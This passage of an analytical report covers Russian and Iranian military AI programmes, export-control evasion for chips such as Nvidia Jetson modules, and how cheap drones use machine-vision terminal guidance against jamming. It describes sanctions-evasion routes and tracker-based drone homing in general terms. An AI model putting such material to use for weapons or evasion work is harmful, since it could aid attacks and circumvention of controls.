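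The target of 130,000 drones is far below the number Russia's armed forces already receive. Putin said in April 2025 that they had received more than 1.5 million drones the year before, including about 4,000 a day of the small type that pilots fly using video goggles. The target cannot include those small drones. The draft plan forecasts a market worth 145 billion roubles (about $1.9 billion) in 2030, which comes to nearly $15,000 per aircraft if the sum covers nothing else, far more than a small battlefield drone costs. The target therefore measures the output of a mostly civilian and dual-use industry of larger aircraft, whether or not they carry AI. The draft's research priorities are more informative about military use: control of swarms, autonomous navigation, machine vision, and radio links and navigation that withstand jamming.

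### What officers write in *Military Thought*

Russian officers discuss AI in *Military Thought*, the journal of the General Staff, and in similar periodicals. Puranen and Kukkola studied such articles from January 2014 to October 2024 and identified seven recurring assumptions. Two concern how the forces would use AI: to speed up command and to put robots into every branch. The other five concern power and status. The Russian writers think AI could offset Western strength cheaply, win control of information, multiply the force of existing weapons, upset nuclear deterrence, and determine whether Russia remains an independent great power.

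CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, which draws on the General Staff's journals, explains how faster command is supposed to work. Software would collect reports from reconnaissance, headquarters and weapons. It would then forecast how far and how fast an attack would advance and what losses to expect, and set out alternative plans for both sides on a map. The commander would choose among them.

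Drafting, presenting and approving documents takes up more than 55 percent of the time commanders have to plan and carry out a mission, so software that handles text could save them a great deal of work. Russian specialists rate it as the least developed kind, at 1 to 3 on the nine-step scale of technology readiness, where 1 is a basic idea and 9 is a system proven in use. They rate image recognition at 6 to 9, including the terminal guidance software that lets a drone finish its attack despite jamming.

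Air defence is the other recurring use. In a July 2022 article translated in CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022), Lieutenant General G. V. Yeryomin and Colonel S. N. Chorny admitted that Russia's measures against small drones were ineffective. Radars missed slow, low-flying aircraft, and the larger missiles cost too much to fire at them. The officers mostly asked for equipment, including cheap small missiles and portable jammers. They gave software a modest role, asking for algorithms that would sort data on incoming aircraft and coordinate guns and jamming.

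For now, most of these writers leave the decision to attack to a person. Bendett found that Russian military thinkers want humans firmly in control in the near term but expect machines to replace them eventually. Azure Forum's *Russian military debates AI development and use* describes the intermediate stage Russian writers foresee, in which people mainly monitor the battle, review robots' decisions and oversee attack orders. The writers Puranen and Kukkola read expect autonomous combat robots in 10 to 15 years. Unlike their Chinese counterparts, they seldom endorse merging human and machine judgement in command.

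Russia has moved faster than that timetable in practice. Ukrainian technicians who examined a Russian drone called the V2U found none of the parts an operator would need to control it, according to CSIS.

Glukhov argued that the operator of an AI-equipped robot sets only the final goal, and that the machine can alter its own program as it learns. Russian law had no rules for using such weapons and did not settle who would answer for the harm they caused. He warned that there might be no one to hold responsible, because the constitution forbids punishing an act that was not an offence at the time. A draft AI law that the government published in March 2026 exempts defence and security uses, so it would not fill this gap.

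The journals' forecasts are poor. In June 2022 Lieutenant General A. V. Serzhantov and two co-authors wrote in *Military Thought* that experts agreed large-scale wars were unlikely before 2030, and that continuous front lines would disappear. Russia was then in the fourth month of the largest European war since 1945, and its army has fought along a continuous front ever since. Puranen and Kukkola also caution that the journal debates do not match what the defence ministry prepares for. While authors predicted wars decided by information, the ministry kept planning for limited high-technology wars and nuclear deterrence.

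The wish to win funding distorts the articles in a more predictable way. Some authors claim that AI might make weapons five to fifteen times as effective; one of the articles cited for this figure is about the air force's own strike aircraft. Glukhov, relying on American military experts, gave a factor of 2 to 2.5. He also opened with a survey of American projects, a common way to argue that Russia must catch up. *Prospects for the application of robotic complexes (systems) with artificial intelligence* (2025) makes a version of this argument for the National Guard, an internal security force, and discusses what such robots could do for it. Admissions of failure are more trustworthy than these estimates because officers have less reason to invent them.

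### Orders from the Kremlin, 2025 and 2026

On 23 April 2025 Putin told the commission that oversees the arms industry to step up the use of "protected domestic software and AI products" in automated command systems. The instruction came near the end of a speech that also covered lasers, unmanned boats and reconnaissance satellites, according to the Kremlin transcript, *Meeting of the Military-Industrial Commission* (2025). Putin remarked that AI now came up at every meeting on every subject.

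Russia had a practical reason to insist on domestic products. Its soldiers had been navigating with AlpineQuest, a map application for hikers, and in early 2025 someone circulated a doctored copy that secretly sent out their locations and files. In November 2025 Putin went further and said that defence, the security services and public administration must rely only on Russian AI. According to CSIS, however, Russian developers routinely adapt foreign open-weight models.

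The State Armament Programme for 2027 to 2036 matters more than any speech, because it determines what the forces buy. Putin opened work on it on 11 June 2025 and said it should use the experience of the war in Ukraine, according to TASS's *Special op lessons, cutting-edge technologies*. CSIS reports that he ordered planners to focus it on the large-scale use of advanced technology, above all AI. AI is less central in the Kremlin's later summary, reported in TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems* (December 2025). The summary includes AI among the technologies the forces will use widely, but the priorities are nuclear forces, space systems, air defence, communications, electronic warfare, command and unmanned vehicles. AI could be used in nearly all of these, but the published wording does not show that it has its own budget. Putin had also asked for AI to feature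 fully in an earlier programme, planned to run to 2033. The new programme was still a draft on 26 December 2025, according to TASS's *Putin holds meeting on state armament programs, defense industry development* (2025).

On 26 February 2026 Putin created a presidential commission on AI, co-chaired by a deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, and Putin's deputy chief of staff, Maxim Oreshkin. According to Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026), its members include the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, the head of the FSB security service, the finance minister and the chief executive of Sberbank, the state bank that builds one of Russia's main language models. The commission is to promote Russian language models, computing centres, chips and the power to run them. CSIS expects the security services and favoured companies to steer large AI projects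 together as a result. That is plausible, but the commission is a coordinating body and most of its published tasks are civilian.

### Plans set beside results

Russia's command systems have long fallen short of what was promised. The army used its Unified Tactical-Level Control System in the 2016 Kavkaz exercises and moved it into production by 2018. In the field, its data links were unreliable, units could not connect consistently, and jamming disrupted it. By early 2025, Russian military scholars conceded that their forces were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in software for managing drones. That August, Belousov announced another tactical system, Svod, and the ministry planned to begin field trials in the autumn.

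CSIS blames organisation more than technology. Russia's defence ministry relies on Soviet-era institutes that are good at missiles but poor at software, and they still collect users' requirements largely through paper questionnaires. Defense News' *Russian defense plan kicks off separate AI development push* (2024) also cites a shortage of people, because the best graduates go elsewhere.

Glaz/Groza, a program of unknown authorship, calculates firing data for artillery after a drone operator marks a target on the screen. The operator then sends corrections based on where the first shell lands. CSIS says this cut the time from detection to impact from hours to minutes. By August 2025 many units were using the program. It relies on ordinary ballistic calculation and digital maps, so the largest gain in command speed that CSIS describes involved little AI.

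The drone maker Kronshtadt promised far more than it delivered. In 2021 the company, known for its large Orion reconnaissance and strike drone, presented an uncrewed combat aircraft called Grom that was to control up to ten small drones named Molniya. An operator would plan the mission and choose the targets. Software would fly the aircraft, divide the tasks and reassign them during the flight. The drones would share data so that another could take over if one was lost. Some drones would scout, while others would attack air defences or act as decoys.

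In 2023 Kronshtadt announced that it was working with another drone maker on software for controlling swarms. CSIS takes this as a sign that Kronshtadt's own attempt had failed. At the Army-2024 arms fair, the company showed only a revised Grom airframe. CSIS found no public evidence that anyone had fielded the swarm, and the Ukrainian soldiers it asked had not seen one. Because Russia readily sends unfinished weapons into combat, this absence is some evidence that the swarm was not usable.

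The Orion was also less advanced than Kronshtadt claimed. The company advertised AI assistance for the drone's operators, but Ukrainian forces repeatedly shot Orions down, and specialists who took the wreckage apart found commercial American components and no onboard computer capable of running advanced recognition software. Kronshtadt and a state aviation institute did develop a more credible product, Mushtra-E, a system for retraining recognition models on a user's own drone footage. By August 2025 Kronshtadt had lost a strategic investor, had mounting debts and faced lawsuits from its subcontractors, and industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy.

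Sanctions hurt Kronshtadt because it needed foreign parts, but cheaper projects prospered under the same restrictions. CSIS also blames the company's dependence on state contracts, its slow development and its habit of announcing more than it could build. Volunteers first built an unrelated drone, also called Molniya, from foam and plywood, and the state paid to expand production after it proved useful at the front. Ukrainian analysts have reported swarm-like behaviour in combat from the V2U, an expendable drone that Kronshtadt did not make. For forecasting, testing by soldiers is therefore better evidence than an announcement by a well-connected firm.

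### Iran: mastery as an aim

The public record of Iran's intentions is much thinner. According to the U.S. Army's *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (2025), the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said on 27 August 2024 that with AI "being a user is not an advantage" and that Iran had to master the deep layers of the technology. This goal is more ambitious than Russia's strategy, whose drafters accept that others will lead. Taken literally, it means Iranians should train their own models and understand how they work, not only run foreign ones.

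Iran's AI funding is too small for that aim. The Army paper says Iran's sovereign wealth fund put more than $100 million into AI projects, and it cites a January 2025 report by the Iranian outlet Nour News that gave a figure of $115 million for research. If Iran spent the whole $115 million on hardware and could find a seller, it could buy fewer than 4,000 H100 chips at around $30,000 each. That is enough to support university research and adapt existing models, but not to train leading ones. An announced allocation also does not prove that the money was spent. In May 2025 the Tehran Times reported that Iranian and Chinese officials were discussing technology partnerships, a more realistic route on this budget.

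According to the Army paper, the IRGC has built AI into drones, missiles and electronic warfare equipment. These uses largely match Russia's, particularly the interest in drones and jamming. The evidence is second-hand, because the paper relies on an article in another US Army publication and quotes no IRGC document. It treats Kim Jong Un's announcements about AI weapons as probably mostly propaganda but does not apply the same caution to Iran, although the IRGC has similar reasons to exaggerate. Iran has also repeatedly paraded drones whose abilities could not be verified, which is another reason for doubt. Neither this paper nor *The Next Battlefield*, from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, cites an Iranian defence journal or doctrine on AI. Russian officers have argued publicly about whether machines should choose targets, but there is no comparable Iranian record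 to check the IRGC's claims against.

Physical evidence gives Iran's claims some support. In June 2025 Ukrainian investigators reported a new jet-powered Shahed whose computer could navigate by itself when the enemy jammed its communications. AGSI is more tentative about the Shahed family, saying only that the drones have "seemingly" integrated AI, and it found no substantial evidence of AI in the drones of the Houthis, whom Iran supplies. AGSI's firmer examples of Iranian AI involve deception. In 2024 Iranian operatives broke into television streams in the United Arab Emirates and showed an AI-generated newsreader. That December the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security described Iranian hackers who used AI-generated faces and voices to win the trust of defence and aerospace employees. Such work requires only tools that others have built, and Khamenei had told Iranians to stop being mere users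 of AI.

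## 2022 to 2026: How chips and parts get past export controls

### What officials expected

On 24 February 2022 President Joe Biden predicted that the new controls would cut off more than half of Russia's high-tech imports and damage its ability to modernise its armed forces. He had some reason for confidence, because Russia makes few advanced chips and the foreign direct product rule gave Washington a legal claim over most of those made elsewhere. By May officials were announcing results, and Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, told a Senate hearing that Russian forces had resorted to taking missile parts from dishwashers and refrigerators.

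American and European politicians repeated the story that Russia was taking chips from dishwashers for its weapons, but no direct evidence for it has appeared, according to *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Conflict Armament Research and Hayes, 2025). In that paper, published by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, Conflict Armament Research presents its teams' findings in Ukraine, and David Hayes, an export-control specialist, examines why the controls fall short.

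Governments kept adding restrictions, and by January 2024 Russia faced more than 16,000, more than any other country. Thirty-nine countries now coordinate their export controls against it. In February 2024 the G7 and the EU updated their Common High Priority List, 50 customs headings with integrated circuits at the top, to show exporters which goods Russian arms makers most needed. If these controls had stopped the trade, the foreign parts in Russian weapons would have become steadily older.

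### Parts in the wreckage

Conflict Armament Research's investigators photograph a weapon where they find it, record the markings on its parts and ask the manufacturers who the buyers were. Since February 2022 they have documented well over 12,000 components from hundreds of Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons. They reach only some of the wreckage, and its condition varies widely, so their percentages are based on a sample.

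The drones continued to contain recently made foreign parts. A Shahed-136 recovered in April 2023 contained a power converter that a Chinese company had made between 9 and 15 January of that year. Investigators identified the makers of more than 1,400 parts across 20 drones of the Shahed-136 pattern, and all but 15 of those parts were foreign.

In a sample of 3,211 components, Russian firms had made 36 percent of those in Russian missiles and 7 percent of those in drones. The best evidence that the controls changed what Russian factories use comes from one Kh-69, a recent air-launched cruise missile, which came down near Kyiv in August 2024, a few months after assembly. Almost half of its 466 datable parts were Russian. The Russian share was 29 percent among parts made in 2021, 90 percent among those made in 2023, and 94 percent among those made in 2024.

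These figures probably overstate how far Russia has replaced imports. A foreign part that passes through several dealers takes longer to reach the factory than one from a Russian plant, so the newest parts in any Russian missile tend to be Russian. But the same figures imply that only about two dozen of the foreign parts dated from 2023. Most of the foreign half was older, which is consistent with a factory using up stock or buying what dealers had left. The Russian parts the investigators describe are voltage converters and transistors, which are much easier to make than processors.

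### Who makes the parts and who ships them

Analysts disagree about whether American or Chinese companies matter more to Russian drones, mainly because they count different things. CSIS started from the DIU's public database, which in January 2026 listed more than 5,350 electronic components from Russian weapons. It kept only the 705 that came from uncrewed aircraft and that onboard software would need (465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors), and sorted them by the location of the maker's head office. American firms had made about 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory and 38 percent of the sensors, or roughly 56 percent of all 705. Chinese firms had made about 16 percent of the sensors but less than 9 percent of all 705.

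Few of the 705 are AI computers. CSIS included every processor that could in theory support AI, as well as accelerometers and gyroscopes, which any drone needs to fly level. Swiss firms account for more than a fifth of the processors, probably because STMicroelectronics, whose cheap microcontrollers steer many hobby drones, has its head office in Geneva. In *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, the American lawyer Jackson (2026) found only nine Nvidia entries among the 6,377 in the database after its update of 13 November 2026. An entry does not show how many weapons carried the part, so a chip from a rare reconnaissance drone can count as much as one used in thousands of Gerans.

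Ukrainian officials estimate that about 60 percent of the foreign parts in Russian weapons arrive through China, whichever country's firms designed them. For example, an American firm might design a processor that a Taiwanese plant makes and a distributor sells to a trader in Shenzhen, who ships it to Moscow. CSIS would record the processor as American, while an official tracing shipments would record it as coming from China. Both would be right, and CSIS calls China the main channel for microelectronics from other countries.

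| Estimate | Who made it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| US firms 57% of processors, 69% of memory, 38% of sensors; Chinese firms under 9% of the total | CSIS, from the DIU's database | The maker's head office, for parts in Russian drones that could support AI |
| US-owned firms, one-third | Conflict Armament Research | The brand on every part documented in Russian missiles and drones |
| China and Taiwan 40%, US 34% | A count that Welsch cites | Foreign parts in Gerans from Alabuga |
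| Chinese suppliers, 80% | The head of Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service | Supply of critical electronics for Russian drones |
| China, about 60% | Ukrainian officials | The route by which foreign parts arrive |

A company's brand on a part does not prove that the company did anything wrong. Conflict Armament Research found no evidence that the manufacturers had exported directly to Russia since the invasion, or to Iran or North Korea, or that they knew of the military use before the sale. Some of the parts were counterfeits. Diversion usually happened later in the supply chain, often at a distributor, and hundreds of traces led back to a handful of large distributors.

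Trade records show that the Russian firm KB Navis, which makes the satellite-navigation unit in several Russian missiles, stopped buying navigation equipment from a European subsidiary immediately after February 2022. At the same time, its trade with a company in China rose sharply, and in 2023 and 2024 China and Hong Kong supplied a much larger share of its imports.

Sanctions on a firm do not necessarily stop its imports. Morion, a Russian maker of the oscillators that keep time in electronic equipment, held 395 contracts with the missile, rocket and aerospace industry before 2022. The United States sanctioned it in October 2024 and the EU in February 2025. Conflict Armament Research found it still importing later that year through a company in China, which forwarded goods to Russia from suppliers in Europe, North America and Asia. The United States had sanctioned that company too, but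 the EU had not.

Hong Kong suits this trade because a company there needs no physical office and its owner can live abroad. A trader whose firm is sanctioned can register another. In June 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began to list addresses as well as names, starting with eight in Hong Kong that shell companies had used. Exporters now need a licence to send sensitive goods to any firm at those addresses, whatever its name. Traders could avoid this by using a different address.

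### The module in the Monochrome missile

On 12 August 2026 Defence Intelligence of Ukraine (DIU) announced that its specialists had found an Nvidia Jetson Orin in the wreckage of an S-71 Monochrome, a new Russian air-launched cruise missile with a range of 300 km and a 250 kg warhead. In *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026), DIU said only that the part may indicate the use of AI. Outside analysts think the module processes camera images to guide the last part of the flight.

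The module cannot have come from stock that Russia bought before the war. Nvidia closed its Russian offices and ended direct sales in 2022, and it released this version of the Jetson, the 16-gigabyte Orin NX, in 2023, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*. Reports differ on the date marked on the chip. *An Nvidia Chip Ended Up in a Russian Missile* (0nlyFacts with Dessy, 2026) gives March 2025, citing the DIU's database, while HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* (2026) gives October 2025. Chipmakers usually stamp their products with a year and a week, so a code such as 2510 would mean the tenth week of 2025, in early March, but could easily be misread as October. That may explain the difference, but either date is at least three years after the ban.

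No one has published sales records showing how the Orin NX module reached Russia, but it is easy to buy. Nvidia sells hundreds of thousands of them a year, perhaps millions, and a German shop listed one for 685 euros including tax, according to 凤凰网's *俄巡航导弹惊现AI芯片！英伟达回应* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in the American magazine Tom's Hardware. Parts found in other Russian weapons suggest where buyers look. The Jetson in the V2U drone was mounted on a board from the Chinese firm Leetop, and the DIU named two Chinese and two Russian companies that it believes helped to supply or assemble that drone's components. War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025), an entry in the DIU's database, lists a Jetson developer kit from a Geran-2. Nvidia sells these kits for learning and testing, so the engineers who fitted it probably bought boxed retail products.

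Jackson cites a July 2024 Reuters report that about $17.6 million of Nvidia goods entered Russia from senders in Hong Kong between August and December 2023. Reuters based the figure on customs records that the American research group C4ADS collected. The shipments included an older Jetson, the TX2, which Ukraine had already found in Russian drones. The total covers Nvidia goods of all kinds, and the records do not establish that every shipment was unlawful.

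Nvidia's replies have become less firm. In 2025, after reports of a Jetson in a Geran drone, a spokesperson said that if any distributor broke US export controls, "we will cut off their supply", according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field testing deadly next gen AI drone*. In August 2026 the company said that its Jetson Orin modules were consumer products for students, developers and startups, were not available in Russia, and were sold used by many resellers. It said "we cannot track products after they are sold" and promised "appropriate action" against customers who violated the controls.

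The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Used modules are resold, and a bare Jetson installed in a drone can run without connecting to Nvidia. But the chip in the Monochrome was at most seventeen months old when the DIU announced the find. In that time, a distributor could have sold it new to a trader at least as easily as a first owner could have used and resold it. Conflict Armament Research's traces of other parts usually led to distributors, and Nvidia does have some influence over those.

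Press reports describe the module as "not export controlled", which is true for most destinations. *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* (Shilov, 2026), for example, contrasts AI accelerators, which are under export controls, with hardware that runs models locally, which is not. But a firm that can sell a Jetson to a robotics laboratory without a licence may still need one if the buyer is acting for the Russian military. US rules also treat a seller who deliberately ignores warning signs as knowing where the goods will go. Guilt therefore depends on what the seller knew or chose to ignore, which is hard to prove when a module has been resold several times.

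In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that Congress respond to reports of Nvidia chips found in Russian drones, according to IANS's *US Senator calls for Congressional action over reports of Nvidia chips* (2026).

### Data-centre chips

Data-centre chips are easier to track than onboard modules, and more effort goes into tracking them than into tracking a 685-euro module. Wccftech's *NVIDIA software service tracks GPU location* describes Nvidia software that shows owners where their data-centre chips are, although it is mainly for managing fleets of chips and relies on the customer's cooperation. Windows Central's *We don't install secret tracking devices in our products* covers a report that American officials had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI chips.

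Yet large shipments have reached Russia. According to CSIS, reporting in 2024 identified India as Russia's largest supplier of restricted technology after China, and the goods included advanced servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips and other high-performance parts. The exporters included drug companies. India has not joined the Western sanctions, so these sales could be legal there. The United States has since sanctioned some Indian firms for supplying Russia.

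At about $30,000 each, the whole $300 million would have bought about 10,000 H100s. On the measure that Russia's national AI strategy seems to use, that is roughly 0.4 exaflop, more than five times the capacity the strategy gave as its starting point. The true number of H100s must be lower, because the $300 million also covers other parts and buyers under sanctions rarely get the normal price. Even a third as many would have added a lot to Russia's computing power. How much of the equipment serves the armed forces is unknown.

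Washington tightened these controls again on 16 November 2026. The new rule restricts sales of advanced AI chips to overseas data centres with links to countries under a US arms embargo, and requires sellers to check who owns or controls their customers. It also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but not India, because officials see a higher risk of diversion in those five countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The choice of these five reflects American concern about China, as do most recent enforcement cases. In November the Commerce Department restricted seven Asian firms while federal investigators examined whether chips had been unlawfully rerouted (Nash, 2026, *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he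 believed people were smuggling computers with his company's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

### Iran's numbered agencies

Iran has built a state system for such purchases. *Iran's hidden web of military agencies* (Finch, Michael and colleagues, Reuters, 2026) identified more than 5,000 agencies whose names begin with MOD, for Ministry of Defence. All of them share the ministry's address in Tehran. They give their founding date as 11 February 1979, the day Ayatollah Khomeini took power, but most date from 2013, when sanctions were cutting Iran's oil exports and weakening its currency. Since January 2025 the network has imported at least $2 billion of hardware, explosives and heavy trucks, including during the 2026 war and the American naval blockade.

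The network seldom sends money across borders, because a transfer might alert sanctions officials. Instead, people Iran trusts use the proceeds of its illicit oil sales, held in foreign banks, to buy goods and ship them to Iran. Of the shipments Reuters reviewed, 97 percent involved no currency transfer. One agency, MOD 346428, imported rocket propellants, explosives, weapons components and trucks over 18 months. The records often list China, Russia or Germany as the country of origin. Reuters found no sign that any Western government had sanctioned any of the numbered agencies. Miad Maleki, a former US Treasury official who helped design the American sanctions, called the network the "complete ecosystem" of the Iranian military's trade.

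The US Treasury disputes the implication that its measures have failed, and says it has severed Iran's economic lifelines. Reuters worked with 240 Analytics, an Israeli-American risk consultancy, on thousands of Iranian bank, company and customs records, and used documents from WikiIran, a leak site that opponents of the government say they run. 240 Analytics and WikiIran both have a side in the conflict. Reuters checked some of the roughly 19,000 import records against shipping documents, social media footage and state media, and four outside experts confirmed that many of the goods could serve missile and drone production. Many could also have civilian uses.

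The investigation mostly covers propellant ingredients, explosives, engine parts and vehicles, so its findings apply only indirectly to AI hardware. But a network that can bring trucks into a blockaded country should have little trouble bringing in a box of onboard modules.

Iran's older routes ran through the same places as Russia's. In 2023 Conflict Armament Research found a Japanese component in the wreckage of a Shahed-136 in Ukraine. It was the same model that UN experts had found in delta-winged drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019. The manufacturer helped establish that the parts came from one production batch, which it had sent in 2017 to a company in Hong Kong, with a Chinese electronics firm as the stated user. The Hong Kong company was not under sanctions at the time but is now.

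Parts and money also move between the three states. Sahara Thunder, a front company for Iran's defence ministry, helped finance the sale of Shaheds to Russia and helped set up production at Alabuga. Leaked emails from February 2023 describe contracts for components and metals, partly paid in gold through an intermediary in the United Arab Emirates. The United States sanctioned Sahara Thunder in April 2024, and Reuters lists it among the end users of the MOD network.

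### North Korea's wholesalers

North Korea is under the strictest embargo of the three and depends most on foreign electronics. Conflict Armament Research identified more than 290 components in a North Korean ballistic missile that hit Kharkiv on 2 January 2024, and all of them were foreign. The group has found no evidence that North Korea makes chips for its own weapons. Nearly half of the parts it has documented in North Korean missiles carry American brands.

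The investigators traced two parts most of the way to the navigation systems of missiles that Russia fired at Ukraine in 2024. Both came from the same European company, which had legally exported them to a distributor in Hong Kong. The company made one in November 2017 and the other in March 2021, and shipped each the following month. The distributor's listed customers were wholesalers in China. One wholesaler had taken part in trade shows for cross-border business with North Korea since at least 2009, and according to press reports Kim Jong Il, then North Korea's leader, visited it in the mid-2000s. Any of the shipments might have looked like an ordinary sale of industrial electronics.

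North Korea also sets up its own companies abroad. Glocom presented itself as a Malaysian firm but was a front for Pan Systems Pyongyang, which the UN's panel of experts found raised money for North Korea's main intelligence agency. People are occasionally prosecuted for breaking sanctions. In 2021 Chan Han Choi, an Australian born in South Korea, pleaded guilty to sanctions offences that included trying to broker sales of North Korean missiles and missile components to Indonesia.

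In January 2025 Conflict Armament Research traced a small signal relay from another North Korean missile to a manufacturer in the EU. The manufacturer said it had lost track of the part because the relay had many civilian uses, several distributors sold it, single units had no serial numbers, and the company could not follow resale over the internet. Nvidia makes much the same argument about the Jetson, although it has more reason to keep records of a module that costs several hundred euros.

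### Whether the controls work

Critics of the controls can point out that Russia launched about five times as many long-range drones in 2025 as in 2024, while the coalition was adding new restrictions every few months. North Korea's missiles show that even a total ban does not stop the supply of ordinary chips. Conflict Armament Research concludes that sanctions have mainly moved Russian buying to countries outside the coalition, where it has largely continued.

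The controls may have worked better than these figures suggest, because nobody can observe how many drones Russia would have built without them. Without controls, a Russian drone maker could order modules directly from Nvidia, with guaranteed delivery and technical support. Now it pays intermediaries, accepts whatever arrives and sometimes receives counterfeits. The best examples for defenders of the controls involve equipment that is bulky or made by few firms. The Kh-69's makers turned to Russian parts, and Iran has struggled to replace its planetary mixers for solid rocket fuel. The Iran Watch panel also found that sanctions held back Iran's drones.

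The extra cost of smuggling matters less for drones with onboard modules. If smuggling doubled the German price of a Jetson, it would add less than 700 euros to each weapon, a few percent of the price of a Geran-2 on any published estimate. The increase would matter for the simplest Molniya, which cost around $300 at first, though versions with better optics and a satellite link cost about $5,000. A smuggled Jetson also runs the same software at the same speed as one bought legally.

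There is little evidence that export controls caused delays. One Chinese part went from the factory into a Shahed drone and on to Ukraine in about three months. Russia missed its drone target for 2025, but Ukrainian strikes may be the reason. The older foreign parts in the Kh-69 suggest that foreign electronics ran short for some missiles, but Russian industry filled much of the gap within two years. Controls that raise costs for a few years can also help domestic competitors grow, and Russia now has a larger market for its own transistors than it had in 2021.

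Hayes argues that the older control regimes have fallen behind the technology. The Common High Priority List does better. Conflict Armament Research checked parts from a Kh-69, a North Korean missile and several Shahed-type drones against the list and found that it covered more than 90 percent of them. But when the organization traced parts, manufacturers and governments often replied that a part was not controlled when it was sold. The EU's general clause on military use covers only certain cases, and exporters can apply it only if they know where the goods will go. Hayes therefore recommends stronger checks on end use and more responsibility for distributors instead of ever longer lists. This looks practical, at least for new parts, because hundreds of supply chains were found to pass through a few large distributors.

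The United States has not yet applied a new rule of this kind to onboard modules. EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia's Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026) reported on 30 November that officials were considering tighter export rules for the Jetson family but had not decided which models, if any, to include. A company that had to give up the Jetson would need to revise its software, adapt its AI models and retest everything, and the Chinese alternatives may be slower.

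Such a rule would do little against small purchases, because shops and laboratories already hold many modules. It could do more against a large programme. Russia launched 7,503 long-range drones in May 2026, and putting a Jetson in every one at that rate would take about 90,000 modules a year. Distributors could hardly overlook orders on that scale if Nvidia sells only a few hundred thousand Orin NX modules a year, but they might if it sells millions.

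## 2023 to 2026: Machine vision in cheap Russian drones

Drones over Ukraine often fail in the last few hundred metres before the target. The pilot's commands and the drone's video both travel by radio, and a jammer beside the target is most effective at the end of the flight, when the drone is closest to the jammer and farthest from its pilot. At 100 km/h a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, and a pilot who loses the video in that time can no longer see where to steer.

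Distance can cut the link even without a jammer. Radio waves at these frequencies travel in nearly straight lines, so a descending drone eventually drops below the operator's horizon. Over flat ground, the maximum range in kilometres is about 4.1 × (√drone height + √antenna height), with both heights in metres. With an antenna on a 10-metre mast, a drone 40 km away loses contact at a height of about 43 metres, a few seconds before impact. Hills and trees can cut contact when the drone is higher. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash", thinks this is the main reason Russia fits automatic guidance to its longer-range drones, according to Kohanets in *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss*.

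Russia and Ukraine have both worked on machine vision since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). The technology helps only if the pilot has already seen the target. The head of one Ukrainian drone company complained in 2024 that Russia put its jammers along the front line rather than beside likely targets, so his drones had trouble keeping contact from launch.

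### From camera image to impact

The pilot locks on by placing a frame around the target on the screen and pressing a button. The software stores the patch of image inside the frame. The camera delivers perhaps 30 new images a second, and in each one the software looks for the area that best matches the stored patch. It searches only near the last position because the target moves only a few pixels between images.

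The autopilot steers according to the position of the match. Against a moving truck, turning until the truck's bearing stops changing works better than pointing the nose at it, which leads to a tail chase. Two objects closing on a constant bearing will collide. Wind complicates this by pushing a light aircraft sideways, and Beskrestnov says guiding a winged drone this way is quite difficult.

Trackers tend to fail by drifting off the target. As the drone closes in, the target grows from a few pixels until it fills the picture, so the software must keep updating its stored image of the target. Each update can let in some background, and after enough of them the drone may be following the road instead of the truck. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet, a Russian one-way attack drone, locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Drift would produce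 that result, but the video alone is not enough to establish the cause.

A tracker of this kind always needs a person to start it. It follows a contrast, such as a dark shape on a pale field, and contains no information about what the shape is. A trained network processes the whole image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "truck" and a score for how well the object fits the label. It can find the truck again after smoke has hidden it, and it can find one that no person has pointed out.

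The network also needs more computing power. According to AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study from November 2026 made with the Molfar Intelligence Institute, a board like the Raspberry Pi 4, a hobby computer the size of a credit card, is enough to hold a drone on a target that an operator has chosen, but detecting and classifying targets takes a more powerful one like the Jetson Orin.

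Small, cheap cameras limit what drones can recognise, even with better processors. A Ukrainian manufacturer with almost two years of tests behind him said in May 2025 that the cameras on pilot-flown drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away. At that distance, a camera with a 90-degree view covers a strip 1,000 metres wide, so a seven-metre tank takes up only four or five pixels of an image 640 pixels across. At 50 metres it takes up about 45. He called the technology "raw" and said the drones had trouble homing on moving targets, although terminal guidance normally worked on longer-range winged drones.

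Machine vision has become cheap and light enough for a drone that costs a few hundred dollars. In the 1980s, American Tomahawk missiles steered by comparing the ground below them with stored images. Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile does the same with a unit that weighs about 20 kg and uses an Intel i386, a 1980s processor design that runs at about 25 MHz. According to AIN, a single-board computer can now do this work.

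### The Lancet

Russia first used machine vision in the Lancet drone, in mid to late 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War. ZALA Aero, a company tied to the Kalashnikov arms group, makes the Lancet. According to CSIS, a reconnaissance drone usually finds a target and sends video to a ground station, where the crew selects the target and passes its coordinates and pictures to the Lancet. A person therefore chooses the target, but it is disputed whether a person or the drone steers in the last seconds.

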